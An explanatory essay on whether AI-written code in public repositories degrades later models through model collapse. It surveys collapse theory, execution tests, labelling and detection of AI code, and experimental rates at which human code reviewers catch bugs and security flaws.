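| 3% | 25% | 43% | 100% |

With exact copying, any d above f eventually removed the defects. Here they never disappear, and their long-run level depends heavily on how good reviewers are. When d is greater than e, every starting point leads to the same long-run level, so a model that starts below it gets worse and one that starts above it gets better. The 100% in the last row is also very far off, since even reaching 90% from a start of 30% would take 66 generations.

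False rejections raise these levels because they remove sound code from the pool. If reviewers also reject 10% of sound changes, the long-run defective share rises from 10% to 11% when d is 50%, but from 24% to 41% when d is 21%. Corrections lower the levels. With f = 0 again, if contributors repaired and resubmitted every change that reviewers caught, the share would settle at 20% instead of 24% for d = 21%, and at 64% instead of 100% for d = 3%.

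These numbers are an illustration and not a forecast. The 5% is invented, and nobody seems to have measured e for real models. Several of the assumptions are unrealistically pessimistic:

- There is no fresh human code, and each model learns only from its predecessor's merged output.
- The error rate e never improves, although developers keep finding better training methods.
- No execution check removes defects before or after review, and no later training rewards working code.
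- The successor writes each defect as often as it saw it and never averages errors out, as Feng and colleagues' classifiers could.

Other assumptions are too optimistic. In the formula, every proposal is reviewed, but much public code never is. If only a third of proposals are reviewed and reviewers catch half the defects in those, the overall detection rate is about 17%, and the defective share settles at 30% instead of 10%. The formula also treats all defects as equally easy to catch and d as constant.

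### What "Strong Model Collapse" proves

Even if training data always includes some human code, that seems insufficient to prevent the build-up of defects in the illustration. A theorem in *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) shows that in a mix of real and synthetic data, a synthetic share of just 1% can be enough for collapse.

The theorem concerns linear regression. Real examples follow one rule, synthetic examples follow a slightly different one, and c² measures the gap between the two. If a share p of the examples is synthetic, the error on real data is approximately

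σ²k/n + p²c²

where n is the number of examples, k is the number of input features (the quantities used to make a prediction), and σ² is the amount of random noise. As the dataset grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the second stays the same. By collapse, Dohmatob and colleagues mean that beyond some point, adding data no longer reduces the error. The model need not get worse from one generation to the next, and it may still be very good.

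The remaining error falls from a quarter of c² when half of the data is synthetic to a hundredth when 10% is, and to a ten-thousandth when 1% is. If the noise σ² is as large as c², a developer with 1% synthetic data would need 10,000 examples per feature before the error from noise fell to the same size as this remaining error.

The result depends on the synthetic share staying constant while the dataset grows without limit. It also depends on the gap staying fixed, which makes the synthetic errors systematic. If every AI-written date search left out the last day, adding more of these searches to the dataset would not correct the error, whereas unrelated errors in different directions could cancel out.

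Dohmatob and colleagues count any training data that deviates from the real distribution as synthetic, so the theorem would apply equally to human-written code with a systematic flaw. If review removed the systematic errors from AI-written code, c² would shrink, and so would the remaining error. The theorem therefore supports this view only to the extent that reviewers keep missing the same kinds of defect.

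Dohmatob and colleagues also trained versions of GPT-2, an early language model, on mixtures of children's stories and good synthetic imitations. Even moderate amounts of synthetic data slowed the models' improvement as the amount of training text grew. The researchers expect the improvement to stop eventually.

### Why the detection rate may fall

It is probably optimistic to assume that reviewers catch a fixed share of defects. Review fatigue and automation bias may both lower that share, and it can fall even without them as subtle defects accumulate.

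An average detection rate is a poor guide to long-run code quality if some kinds of defect always get through. Suppose again that reviewers catch every obvious defect and no subtle ones, and that training spoils 5% of the sound code in each generation, half of it in obvious ways and half in subtle ways. Reviewers would then catch 50% of the new defects. If they caught every kind of defect at that rate, the defective share of merged code would settle at about 5%. Instead, the subtle defects accumulate. Starting from clean code, they affect 13% of the merged code after five generations, 25% after ten and 47% after twenty.

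Reviewers also learn from the code they read. Somebody who has read hundreds of date searches with the same flaw may start to think that this is how to write one. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) replaces Ferbach and colleagues' assumption of fixed preferences with preferences that change along with the model whose output people select. It identifies two risks, drifting preferences and a collapse of diversity. Yi and colleagues found that repeated filtering moves a model towards its judge's beliefs. If the judge's beliefs are also moving towards the model's, human judgement no longer gives the model a fixed standard.

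Le describes an economic version of the same problem. In Le's model, people can either find out a fact themselves, at a cost, or ask an AI for free, and the next AI learns from what they write. While the AI is accurate, more people ask it and fewer find things out, so the next AI's training data gets worse. This continues until asking is no better than finding out. If finding out costs 30% of the value of a correct answer, the AI's accuracy settles at 70%.

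The result changes if people can easily check an answer. When the effort of checking equals 5% of the value of a correct answer, accuracy settles at about 93%. Le hasn't tested these predictions on real users, and they assume that checking always reveals any error. Still, they suggest that running the code or reading the library's documentation adds something to a review that asking an AI assistant for its opinion does not.

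### Variety that reviewers never see

Catching every defect would not bring back the binary search, because reviewers can't accept one that no model proposes. A reviewer could ask for it in a comment or write it, but only if they know the technique and think it is worth the delay.

Selection can also speed up the loss. In Le's experiments with OPT-125m, keeping the half of the output to which the model assigned the highest probability left only 5% of the rare words after ten generations, compared with 57% for a random half. Human reviewers use other criteria, but a preference for familiar-looking code would also tend to remove unusual code. When Le's simpler models trained on samples chosen for their rare words, they kept more of those words but got worse at predicting human text, because the filter also kept the errors around them. Reviewers who want to preserve unusual code therefore have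 to be able to distinguish it from mistakes.

Simple counts may not reveal the loss. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) repeatedly retrained an image generator on a mixture of real clothing pictures and its own output, some of it with added noise. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Similarly, a dataset could contain as many database queries as before while the best-designed ones became scarce.

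Test scores can even improve at first. In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) retrained GPT-2 on its own output and tracked its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text. Over two generations, perplexity improved from 30.9 to 23.0, while the entropy of the model's predictions (how widely they spread over possible next words) fell from 3.48 to 2.64. By the tenth generation, perplexity had risen to 208.

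Later generations were also harder to repair. In a similar experiment with a small model that writes children's stories, Zhang trained different generations further on a mixture with 0.5% real data. Perplexity fell to 57 for the fourth generation but only to 124 for the eighth. With 10% real data and four times as much training, both fell below 40. A developer who waits until scores worsen may therefore need much more human-written data to undo the damage.

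## The view that other safeguards matter more than review

People who take this view can grant that reviewers miss most defects. Training data still contains human-written code from before AI tools existed, and model developers can run code to check whether it works and choose what to train on. The calculation in which defects accumulate over generations leaves out these safeguards.

Old code alone makes a large difference. Suppose again that training spoils 5% of the sound code in each generation (e), but that a fixed share m of every training set is human-written code, of which a share h is defective. The rest is the previous model's merged output. If a share x of one model's proposals is defective, the share for the next model is

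x′ = e + (1 − e)[mh + (1 − m)(1 − d)x/(1 − dx)]

With h = 5%, the defective share settles at these levels in the long run:

| Human-written share of the training data (m) | No review | d = 21% | d = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 24% | 10% |
| 10% | 38% | 18% | 10% |
| 50% | 14% | 12% | 10% |

Reviewers who catch half of all defects lower the long-run defect share only from 14% to 10% when half of the training data is human-written, but from 100% to 10% when none of it is. The case that other safeguards matter more than review therefore depends on how much human-written code stays in the training data.

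### Adding to old data instead of replacing it

In the best-known experiments on model collapse, each model trained mostly or entirely on its predecessor's output. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that real training sets grow instead. Successive generations of Meta's Llama models, for example, trained on 1.4 trillion, 2 trillion and 15 trillion tokens. Meta presumably kept the old text and added new text each time.

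They tested the difference with language models of 9 to 125 million parameters and TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. The first model trained on the original stories and wrote a new collection of the same size. In one series, each later model trained only on the previous model's stories. In another, it trained on those stories and everything before them. When new stories replaced old ones, the models' error on stories like the originals rose over the generations, and an eighth-generation model wrote about "Grandma's possibilitant". When the stories accumulated, the error stayed level or fell.

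Accumulation also gives later models more data, which could have explained the result. The researchers therefore ran a series in which each purely synthetic collection was as large as the accumulated one. Those models still got worse, though more slowly, so the original stories were doing some of the work. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote those "original" stories, so the experiment tests the value of a fixed starting point more than the value of human writing.)

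Linear regression helps to explain why. Suppose that each model estimates a rule from T noisy examples, and that this estimate misses the rule behind the examples by a random amount ε. If every dataset replaces the last one, generation n takes over its predecessor's rule and adds a whole new miss:

wₙ = wₙ₋₁ + εₙ

Independent misses partly cancel, but their expected squares add up, so the expected squared error after n generations is n times that of the first model. With accumulation, the newest examples make up only 1/n of the pool, and their noise moves the estimate by only 1/n as much:

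wₙ = wₙ₋₁ + εₙ/n

The squared error is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² times that of the first model. This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. In the control series, where larger synthetic datasets replace the old data, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows slowly but without limit.

| Generation | Synthetic data replace old data | Larger synthetic datasets replace old data | Synthetic data accumulate with old data |
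|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

### Why a limit on the error may not be enough

A model's error can stay below a limit and still be much higher than it should be. By the tenth generation, the model trained on accumulated data has an error of 1.55, even though it has trained on ten times as much data as the first. The same amount of real data would have reduced the error to 0.1.

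Accumulation also protected some kinds of data less well than others. Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model that generates faces, and its error rose even when the images accumulated, though much more slowly than with replacement. The faces still varied in major features such as gender, but the model no longer seemed to produce details like glasses. The equivalent for code would be a model that still produces common designs but no longer writes the binary search.

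The limit of 1.64 also holds only if the errors are random. If every generation instead shifts the rule by the same amount b in the same direction, the total shift has no upper limit. Accumulation reduces the nth generation's shift to b/n, but the shifts still add up to 2.9b after ten generations and 5.2b after a hundred. So if every model tends slightly to leave out the last day of a date range, old code slows the spread of that error but doesn't stop it, whereas reviewers who recognise the error could.

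Computing budgets are another difficulty. If each generation adds as much code as the original dataset held, human-written code makes up a tenth of the pool by the tenth generation. A developer who lacks the compute to train on the whole pool, and samples it evenly, gets a training set that is 10% human-written and leaves most of the old code unused. At that share, the difference between d = 21% and d = 50% in the first table starts to matter again. The developer could favour old code when sampling, but old code calls old versions of libraries, and a model also has to learn the new ones.

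A model can benefit from human data without training on it directly. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) examines networks of models that learn from each other's output. In one example, a model trains only on another model's output and doesn't collapse, because the other model draws only on stable sources. But a model does collapse if it learns from an unstable model, whether directly or through other models. Public repositories mix the output of many companies' models, so a dataset builder who relies on this result would have to know which of those models are stable.

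### What counts as collapse

The disagreement is partly about what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' mathematical result treats it as error that grows without limit, so by definition their accumulating models avoid it. Dohmatob and colleagues say a model has collapsed when more data stops helping, which can happen to a very good model. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) defines collapse as being almost certain, after enough generations, to be at least some fixed distance from the truth, however large each dataset is. The face generator that stopped producing faces with glasses had clearly lost variety, but its slowly rising error might never have counted as collapse under a definition that requires unlimited growth.

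Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, add that researchers often leave out how long collapse takes. In a simple model where each generation copies a random sample of D items from the last, the expected time until only one kind of item remains is proportional to D × H, where H is the entropy (a measure of variety) of the original data. For N equally common kinds, H is log N. With a billion items, total collapse would take billions of generations, so they conclude that on this model it poses virtually no present threat. But rare items disappear much sooner, and they note that this may be the more relevant timescale.

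Larger models won't necessarily solve the problem. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which larger models or datasets amplified collapse.

### Running the code

Unlike human reviewers, execution checks don't get tired. Model developers can use them too, for example to throw out training examples that don't compile.

Developers can also use tests to correct a model after pretraining, through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a task several times, and a program scores each attempt. Suppose it writes eight versions of the date search and five pass the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.625. In a common form of the method, each passing version counts as 0.375 better than average and each failing one as 0.625 worse. Training then makes the model more likely to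 write code like the passing versions and less likely to write code like the failing ones. If one of the tests covers the last day of the range, this training can correct a model that picked up the faulty search from public code, without anyone having to find the bad examples in the training data.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes pretraining as the stage that gives a model its knowledge and later training as the stage that lets the model use that knowledge. This would fit Al-Kaswan and colleagues' evidence that models may encode the correct version of a line even when they write the buggy one.

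The weakness of this safeguard is that code can pass the tests and still have faults they don't cover. An experiment published in March 2026 measured this by having four active maintainers of three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) review 296 AI-written changes. Of these, 265 had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of GitHub issues. The newest of the five models that wrote them were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and they didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

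The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human-written changes, so the researchers divided every acceptance rate by 0.68 to adjust for the maintainers' inconsistency. A model with a raw rate of 34% therefore counts as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have declined to merge roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Across the five models, the adjusted merge rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test score.

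Some of the changes were rejected only for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the issue, although they had passed every test. A training pipeline that relied on tests alone would have kept all of them.

The experiment probably overstates how much AI code maintainers would reject today. The agents had one attempt and could not respond to comments as a human contributor would, and the models are more than a year old. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks. The 68% figure also weakens the case for relying on review instead. If all 47 human-written changes were sound, the maintainers wrongly rejected 32% of them, although in practice many of those contributors would have made the requested changes and had their code merged.

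Benchmark scores may also overstate the models' ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark increasingly contaminated, meaning that models have been trained on its material. Contamination doesn't explain why maintainers rejected so many passing changes, since a model that had memorized the original fix should have been more likely to produce a change they would accept.

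Tests can reject good code too. In an analysis of coding benchmarks, OpenAI warns that tests from pull requests can be too strict, because they were written to check one particular change and not every valid solution. This seems to have been rare in the maintainers' experiment. They looked at failing changes for 27 issues and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

### Rapid progress while AI-written code spread

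Model developers seem to benefit from choosing better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired the publicly known training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from each of those years. They trained small models on the combinations and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Better data had the same effect as 12 times as much computing power, and better models the same effect as 3.7 times as much. The gains from data came from broader collection as well as better filtering, and the benchmarks didn't test code, so the results are only indirect evidence that developers can filter out bad AI-written programs.

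More direct evidence about code appeared in November 2026, when OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. To calculate it, researchers show a model text that was not in its training data and record the probability it gave to each actual next token. They then average the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 90% gives 0.11, so lower is better.

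OpenAI tested 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the results for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%. Kaplan (2026) reported in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time.

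Newer models predict a fixed sample of code better than older ones did, and they improved fastest in the months when agents' share of new pull requests on GitHub more than doubled. This rules out one version of the worry about AI-written code, that it has already ruined the training data. If it had, newer models should predict the sample worse.

It doesn't follow that AI-written code did no harm, because many other things changed at the same time. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that the sudden drop came after OpenAI, having failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If that is right, we still can't tell whether the loss would have fallen even faster with cleaner data, since OpenAI didn't train a second set of models without AI-written code. The public also doesn't know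 how much AI-written code was in the training data. Models released in early 2026 must have learned from code collected earlier, when there was less AI-written code.

The earlier, slower period is just as ambiguous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years before. Someone who believes in model collapse could take this as a symptom, but scores would also have stayed flat if OpenAI wasn't scaling up its pretraining. Mowshowitz also mentions that OpenAI's sample of code is small, and that a change in how its models split text into tokens may have distorted the comparison.

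Pretraining loss is a poor measure of defects. Predicting what the programmer wrote lowers the loss, even when the code contains a bug. Averaging also hides worse predictions of rare patterns. If a model forgot a technique that accounts for one token in a thousand, and its loss on those tokens rose by 5, the overall loss would rise by only 0.005, a small fraction of the current yearly improvement. In Zhang's experiment with GPT-2, the model's predictions of real text improved for two generations while its output was already losing variety.

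### Labels and detectors

If model developers knew which code was AI-written, they could measure its effect or limit how much of it they use. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* states that contributors should identify AI assistance with an "Assisted-by" tag that gives the agent's name and the model version. The person who submits a change must also review all AI-generated code in it and take full responsibility. An AI agent must not add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code.

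The tag depends on contributors' honesty. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that Sasha Levin, the developer who pushed for the policy, promised to document it but did not commit to enforcing it. Contributors also have a reason not to disclose AI use, since some maintainers reject changes merely because they look AI-generated.

Kernel developers disagree about what the label is for. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, proposed in July to stop naming specific models, arguing that the names give software companies free advertising and add little useful information. According to a note sent with the proposal, at least one maintainer was already removing the tags before applying changes. Brauner's earlier draft, *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, suggested a generic tag such as "Assisted-by: LLM", so reviewers would still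 know to take extra care. That may be enough for reviewers, but a researcher studying whether defects pass from one model to the next would need the model's name and, ideally, a record of which lines it wrote.

Even an accurate tag may not reach the people who build datasets. The tag is in the commit message, which The Stack v3 leaves out, so a developer would have to trace each line back to the commit that introduced it.

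Detectors try to identify AI-written code without anyone's cooperation. The classifier that Daniotti and colleagues built was accurate enough to estimate the total share of AI-written functions because they could correct the total for known error rates, but a decision about a single file can't be corrected this way. Suppose a developer has 1,000 functions, 300 of them AI-written, and a detector that flags 90% of the AI-written ones and 5% of the others. Deleting everything it flags removes 270 AI-written and 35 human-written functions, and the AI-written share falls from 30% to about 4%. But detectors can do worse on code from newer models. If this one flagged only half of the AI-written functions, the share would fall only to 18%, and the developer could not tell without new labelled examples.

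Deleting AI-written code improves the training data only if that code is worse than the code that remains. If the same share of each is defective, deletion leaves the developer with less data and the same proportion of defective code.

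## How many defects human reviewers find

Whether the first two views hold depends on the detection rate. In the calculation where training adds new defects in each generation, detection rates of 50%, 21% and 3% led to very different long-run results. Experiments with real reviewers have produced all three rates. The rate depends mostly on the kind of defect and on whether the reviewer is looking for it.

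### Two ways to measure detection

The cleanest method is to plant a known defect in a piece of code and count how many reviewers report it. Researchers then know what there was to find, which nobody knows about real code. But the result depends on the defect they choose, because reviewers find obvious defects much more often than obscure ones. Participants also review unfamiliar code that they will never have to maintain, and they know they are being studied. These experiments tend to give every participant defective code, with no sound changes to reject, so they can estimate d but not f.

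The other method starts with bugs found after the merge. When a developer fixes one, the project's history shows which earlier change introduced the faulty line, and often who approved it. This method covers real code and real reviewers, but only bugs that someone eventually noticed. Calculating a detection rate also requires counting the bugs that reviewers caught before the merge, which are harder to find in the records.

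A study that includes both caught and missed defects may still not give a detection rate. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) collected 516 reviews in Google's Chromium OS project that had caught a security defect and 374 that had let one through. The first group makes up 58% of the total, but this is a poor estimate of how often reviewers catch security defects. The researchers built the two groups to find out how successful and unsuccessful reviews differ, so the group sizes partly depend on the search method. Neither group includes defects that nobody has discovered yet.

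### Why the high rates of formal inspections don't carry over

The highest figures come from formal inspection, an older and more demanding kind of review that Michael Fagan of IBM described in 1976. It is a highly structured process in which several people examine the code and meet to discuss it. According to *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020), inspection of one IBM system found 38 defects per thousand lines of code, compared with 8 for unit tests (tests of small pieces of a program). Inspection accounted for 82% of all defects found.

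The 82% is a share of known defects. It is almost exactly 38 out of 46, so it seems to compare inspection only with unit tests. Any defects that both missed would lower the figure.

Most projects now use a lighter process than inspections. Reviewers read a change on their own, when they have time, and leave comments in a tool such as GitHub. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, explain that organisations adopted this process because inspections were inefficient, but that it removed the structure and checks that kept inspections reliable. Its results are less predictable, and findings about inspections don't transfer to it easily.

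The procedure may matter less than this suggests. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* also describes research in which reviewers' expertise was the best predictor of how many defects they found, while changes to the process made almost no difference. An expert who knows the project may therefore do well even without a meeting. But not every pull request gets such a reviewer, and we can't infer from the IBM figure how well other reviewers do.

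### Ordinary bugs

In experiments on today's lighter code review, people find about half of the ordinary bugs. In *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 people, 72 of them software developers, reviewed a Java change with two planted bugs. One function was supposed to give a 10% discount to customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but a boundary error left out level 2. In another, a missing "break" statement made the code for British shipping costs continue into the next case, which doubled the price.

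The researchers asked participants to review the code as they normally would and did not mention any bugs. 49% of participants found the discount bug and 47% found the shipping bug, although the file order also affected how many found the discount bug. Neither bug was especially obscure. The comment above the discount function stated the correct rule, so a reviewer only had to compare it with the code a few lines below.

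The value of d implied by these figures depends on what happens after a reviewer finds a bug. In this experiment, 72% of participants found at least one of the two bugs, but only 25% found both. If the project rejected every change with a known bug, reviewers would stop this change 72% of the time. If reviewers instead asked the author to fix the bugs they had found and then merged the result, the merged version would be free of both bugs only 25% of the time.

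Finding one bug was also a poor guide to whether the same person would find the other. Twenty-six participants found both and 30 found neither, close to the roughly 25 and 29 expected if the two were unrelated. A project therefore can't assume that a reviewer who has caught one bug has caught the rest.

An experiment with short Java and Python programs gave a similar result. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), professional developers who reviewed without AI help found a median of 50% of the planted issues, which included poor structure and documentation as well as functional bugs. The developers could run the programs and their tests. The result rests on only 24 reviews, but six of the nine earlier controlled experiments on code review that the paper lists were also small, with fewer than 20 participants.

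### Security flaws

Detection rates for security flaws vary much more. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' holidays. The code had two versions, each with a different security flaw caused by failing to check user input. In one, an attacker could change a database query by typing part of a command into an ID field, a well-known attack called SQL injection. The other accepted a negative number where only a positive one made sense, which a user could exploit.

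Of the 80 people who reviewed the first version, 65% found the SQL injection, while 21% of the 66 who reviewed the second found the unchecked number. Both flaws are easy to fix once noticed, but SQL injection is a textbook example that many developers recognise on sight, whereas participants had to work out how somebody might misuse a negative number. Both versions also contained an ordinary boundary bug, which 52% of all participants found, close to the rates in *First Come First Served*.

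The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming it, and let those who had missed it look again. This raised the share who had found the SQL injection to 81% and the share who had found the unchecked number to 32%. Some people had therefore missed the flaw only because they were not thinking about security. But more than two thirds of those whose code contained the unchecked number still missed it after the warning.

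In a 2022 experiment, Braz and colleagues directly tested how instructions affect reviewers. The 150 participants, most of whom reviewed code daily, examined a 160-line change that let people register for a web service and contained two planted flaws. If a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break quickly. The researchers told participants to assume that the code compiled and passed all its tests, so the experiment measured how well reviewers find flaws that those checks miss.

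The participants were split at random into four groups:

| Instructions | Participants | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Look for security problems, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Look for security problems, with a seven-item checklist tailored to the change | 41 | 46% | 68% |

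Telling reviewers to look for security problems raised the probability of finding a flaw, averaged over both flaws, from 12% in the first group to 54% in the other three. Braz and colleagues describe this as making detection eight times more likely, but that figure refers to the odds. The checklists made no significant difference beyond that of the instruction, even though the shorter one contained only items relevant to the change.

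The participants' explanations suggest why. People in the first group often said they had concentrated on other things, and one was "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". The only one who noticed the logged password worked for a bank that warns its staff about this kind of mistake. But many of those who missed MD5, including some with a checklist, did not know it was unsafe. A reminder can therefore make reviewers look for security flaws without enabling them to recognise a particular one.

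The first group was small, so the rates are uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of about 1% to 15% for the logged password and 11% to 38% for MD5. The participants may also have been unusually conscientious, since fewer than a third of the people who opened the experiment completed it. Even so, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between the first group and the others.

Everyday review probably resembles the first group more than the others. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed about 180 developers, more than half of whom worked on security-sensitive software. When asked what they focused on during review, only nine mentioned security. When asked about security directly, 111 said they always considered it. *A security perspective on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli, 2016) found that only about 1% of review comments in Chromium, the open-source project behind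 Google's browser, concerned possible security flaws. That figure alone doesn't show neglect, because most changes may have had no security problem to comment on.

A colleague's comment can also remind reviewers to look for a type of bug. In an experiment with 85 practitioners and students, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, showed some participants an existing comment about a type of bug that reviewers don't normally consider. Those participants were more likely to find another bug of that type, and the comment did not affect their chances of finding other types.

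### Adding more reviewers

A project that wants to catch more defects can ask more people to review the code. Braz and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application for security problems. None of the developers found all seven known vulnerabilities, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate.

If a share q of reviewers would find a particular defect, and n randomly chosen reviewers work separately, the probability that at least one of them finds it is

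1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

At the detection rates in these experiments, a project would need four reviewers for a 90% chance of catching the discount bug, ten for the use of MD5, and about 75 for the logged password. Few projects could assign even ten reviewers to each change, so a specialist would be a better choice for security-sensitive code. When Braz and colleagues tested their 2022 materials on two security engineers, each found both flaws.

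More reviewers may also mean more false alarms. In the 2013 experiment, developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Review improves the merged code only if the detection rate d is higher than the false rejection rate f, and f may have been as high as 32% in the blind test with maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. With that f and a d of 21%, if 30% of proposals were defective, 33% of the merged code would be.

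This combination is hypothetical because the two rates come from different people doing different tasks. But it means a study has to measure both rates to find out whether review improves the pool.

### Bugs in code that reviewers approved

The largest of these studies, *Investigating Code Review Quality* (Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, 2015), traced later fixes back to the changes they corrected. It examined 28,127 reviews of changes merged in 2013 by Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser and requires at least one reviewer to evaluate every change. The study classified 54% of those reviews as having missed a bug.

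The researchers used an algorithm to find the change that introduced each bug. It lists the lines that a later fix removed or replaced, then finds the change that had last modified each of those lines. If that change was made before somebody reported the bug, it counts as having introduced the bug.

The 54% does not measure the share of bugs that Mozilla's reviewers miss. Mozilla's tracker does not separate bug reports from feature requests, so the researchers treated every later change as a fix. If a developer rewrote a working line to add a feature, the review of the original line could count as having missed a bug. In a manual check of 100 commits, 9% of the changes that the algorithm flagged as causing bugs had altered only formatting, comments or empty lines.

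The algorithm also misses some real bugs. It ignores lines that a fix adds rather than changes, so it could not trace the missing "break" statement or many missing input checks. It also misses bugs that nobody had reported by mid-2014.

The 54% figure is the share of changes that were defective after review, so even if it is accurate, it is compatible with many detection rates. If reviewers never rejected sound changes, it could mean that 60% of the proposed changes were defective and reviewers caught 21% of those, or that 70% were defective and reviewers caught half. Earlier estimates of the share of changes that introduce bugs ranged from 10% to 74%, depending on the project.

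The study is more useful for comparing reviews. Kononenko and colleagues found that experienced reviewers were less likely to approve a buggy change, and that larger changes and longer review queues were associated with more missed bugs. Reviews did better when more developers joined the discussion. "Super reviews", an extra check by senior developers that Mozilla requires for changes to its core infrastructure, also did better. But together, the factors they examined explained only 12–17% of the variation.

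Kononenko and colleagues counted how many reviews somebody had completed, not how long they had worked as a developer, so their finding about experience may not conflict with the 2013 experiment, which measured something different. In the 2021 experiment on input validation, people who reviewed code more often were also more likely to find the flaw, while their years of professional experience made no significant difference. Practice at reviewing may therefore help more than years of experience.

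Some of the bugs that reviewers miss are visible in the change itself. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best AI reviewer caught 64.2% of a set of bugs that people had found only after the merge.

### What reviewers comment on

Reviewers do more than find bugs. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius found that most of the problems reviewers raised concerned maintainability, meaning how easy code is to understand and change. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) found that developers mainly hope to find defects, but that reviews also spread knowledge and prompt discussion of other solutions.

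*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* shows a similar pattern. Developers working without AI missed half of the issues that the researchers had planted, but they also reported many others, for an average of 7.7 issues per program. Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 (no need to fix before approval) to 3 (must be fixed). The planted issues averaged 2.2 and the additional ones 1.8, so reviewers spent part of their effort on problems that mattered less.

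These smaller corrections may still improve training data. Suppose a reviewer of the date search asks the author to rename a misleading variable and use the shop's existing search function instead of writing a second one, but doesn't notice that the results omit the last day of the range. The review would count as a failure in an experiment on bug detection. But the merged code is clearer and contains less duplication, and a successor model can learn from that. Review could therefore make later models' code more readable without making it more correct.

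### Rates by type of defect and task

The planted-defect experiments give these rates for individual reviewers:

| Defect | What reviewers were told to look for | Share found | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Nothing specific | 65% | Braz and colleagues, 2021 |
| Boundary mistakes and a missing "break" | Nothing specific | 47–52% | *First Come First Served*; Braz and colleagues, 2021 |
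| Mixed issues in short programs | Quality issues | 50% (median) | *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* |
| Unchecked number; use of MD5 | Nothing specific | 21% for each | Braz and colleagues, 2021; Braz and colleagues, 2022 |
| Password written to a log | Nothing specific | 3% | Braz and colleagues, 2022 |
| Logged password; use of MD5 | Security problems | 46% and 61% | Braz and colleagues, 2022 |

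A reasonable guess is that reviewers catch about 50% of ordinary bugs in a short change. For security flaws that don't resemble a famous attack, the rate is more likely between 3% and 21%, unless the reviewer is looking for them. These estimates fit the assumption that some kinds of defect get through review far more often than others, and subtle defects build up over generations when this happens.

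These rates may be too high or too low for real pull requests. The changes were short, and the researchers excluded people who showed little sign of taking the task seriously, so ordinary reviewers may do worse. But maintainers may do better, because they know their own code, can ask the author questions and have to deal with any defects they miss. Braz and colleagues acknowledge that people may pay more attention when they review software they work on. AI-written changes add another uncertainty, because agents may make different mistakes from the ones researchers planted.

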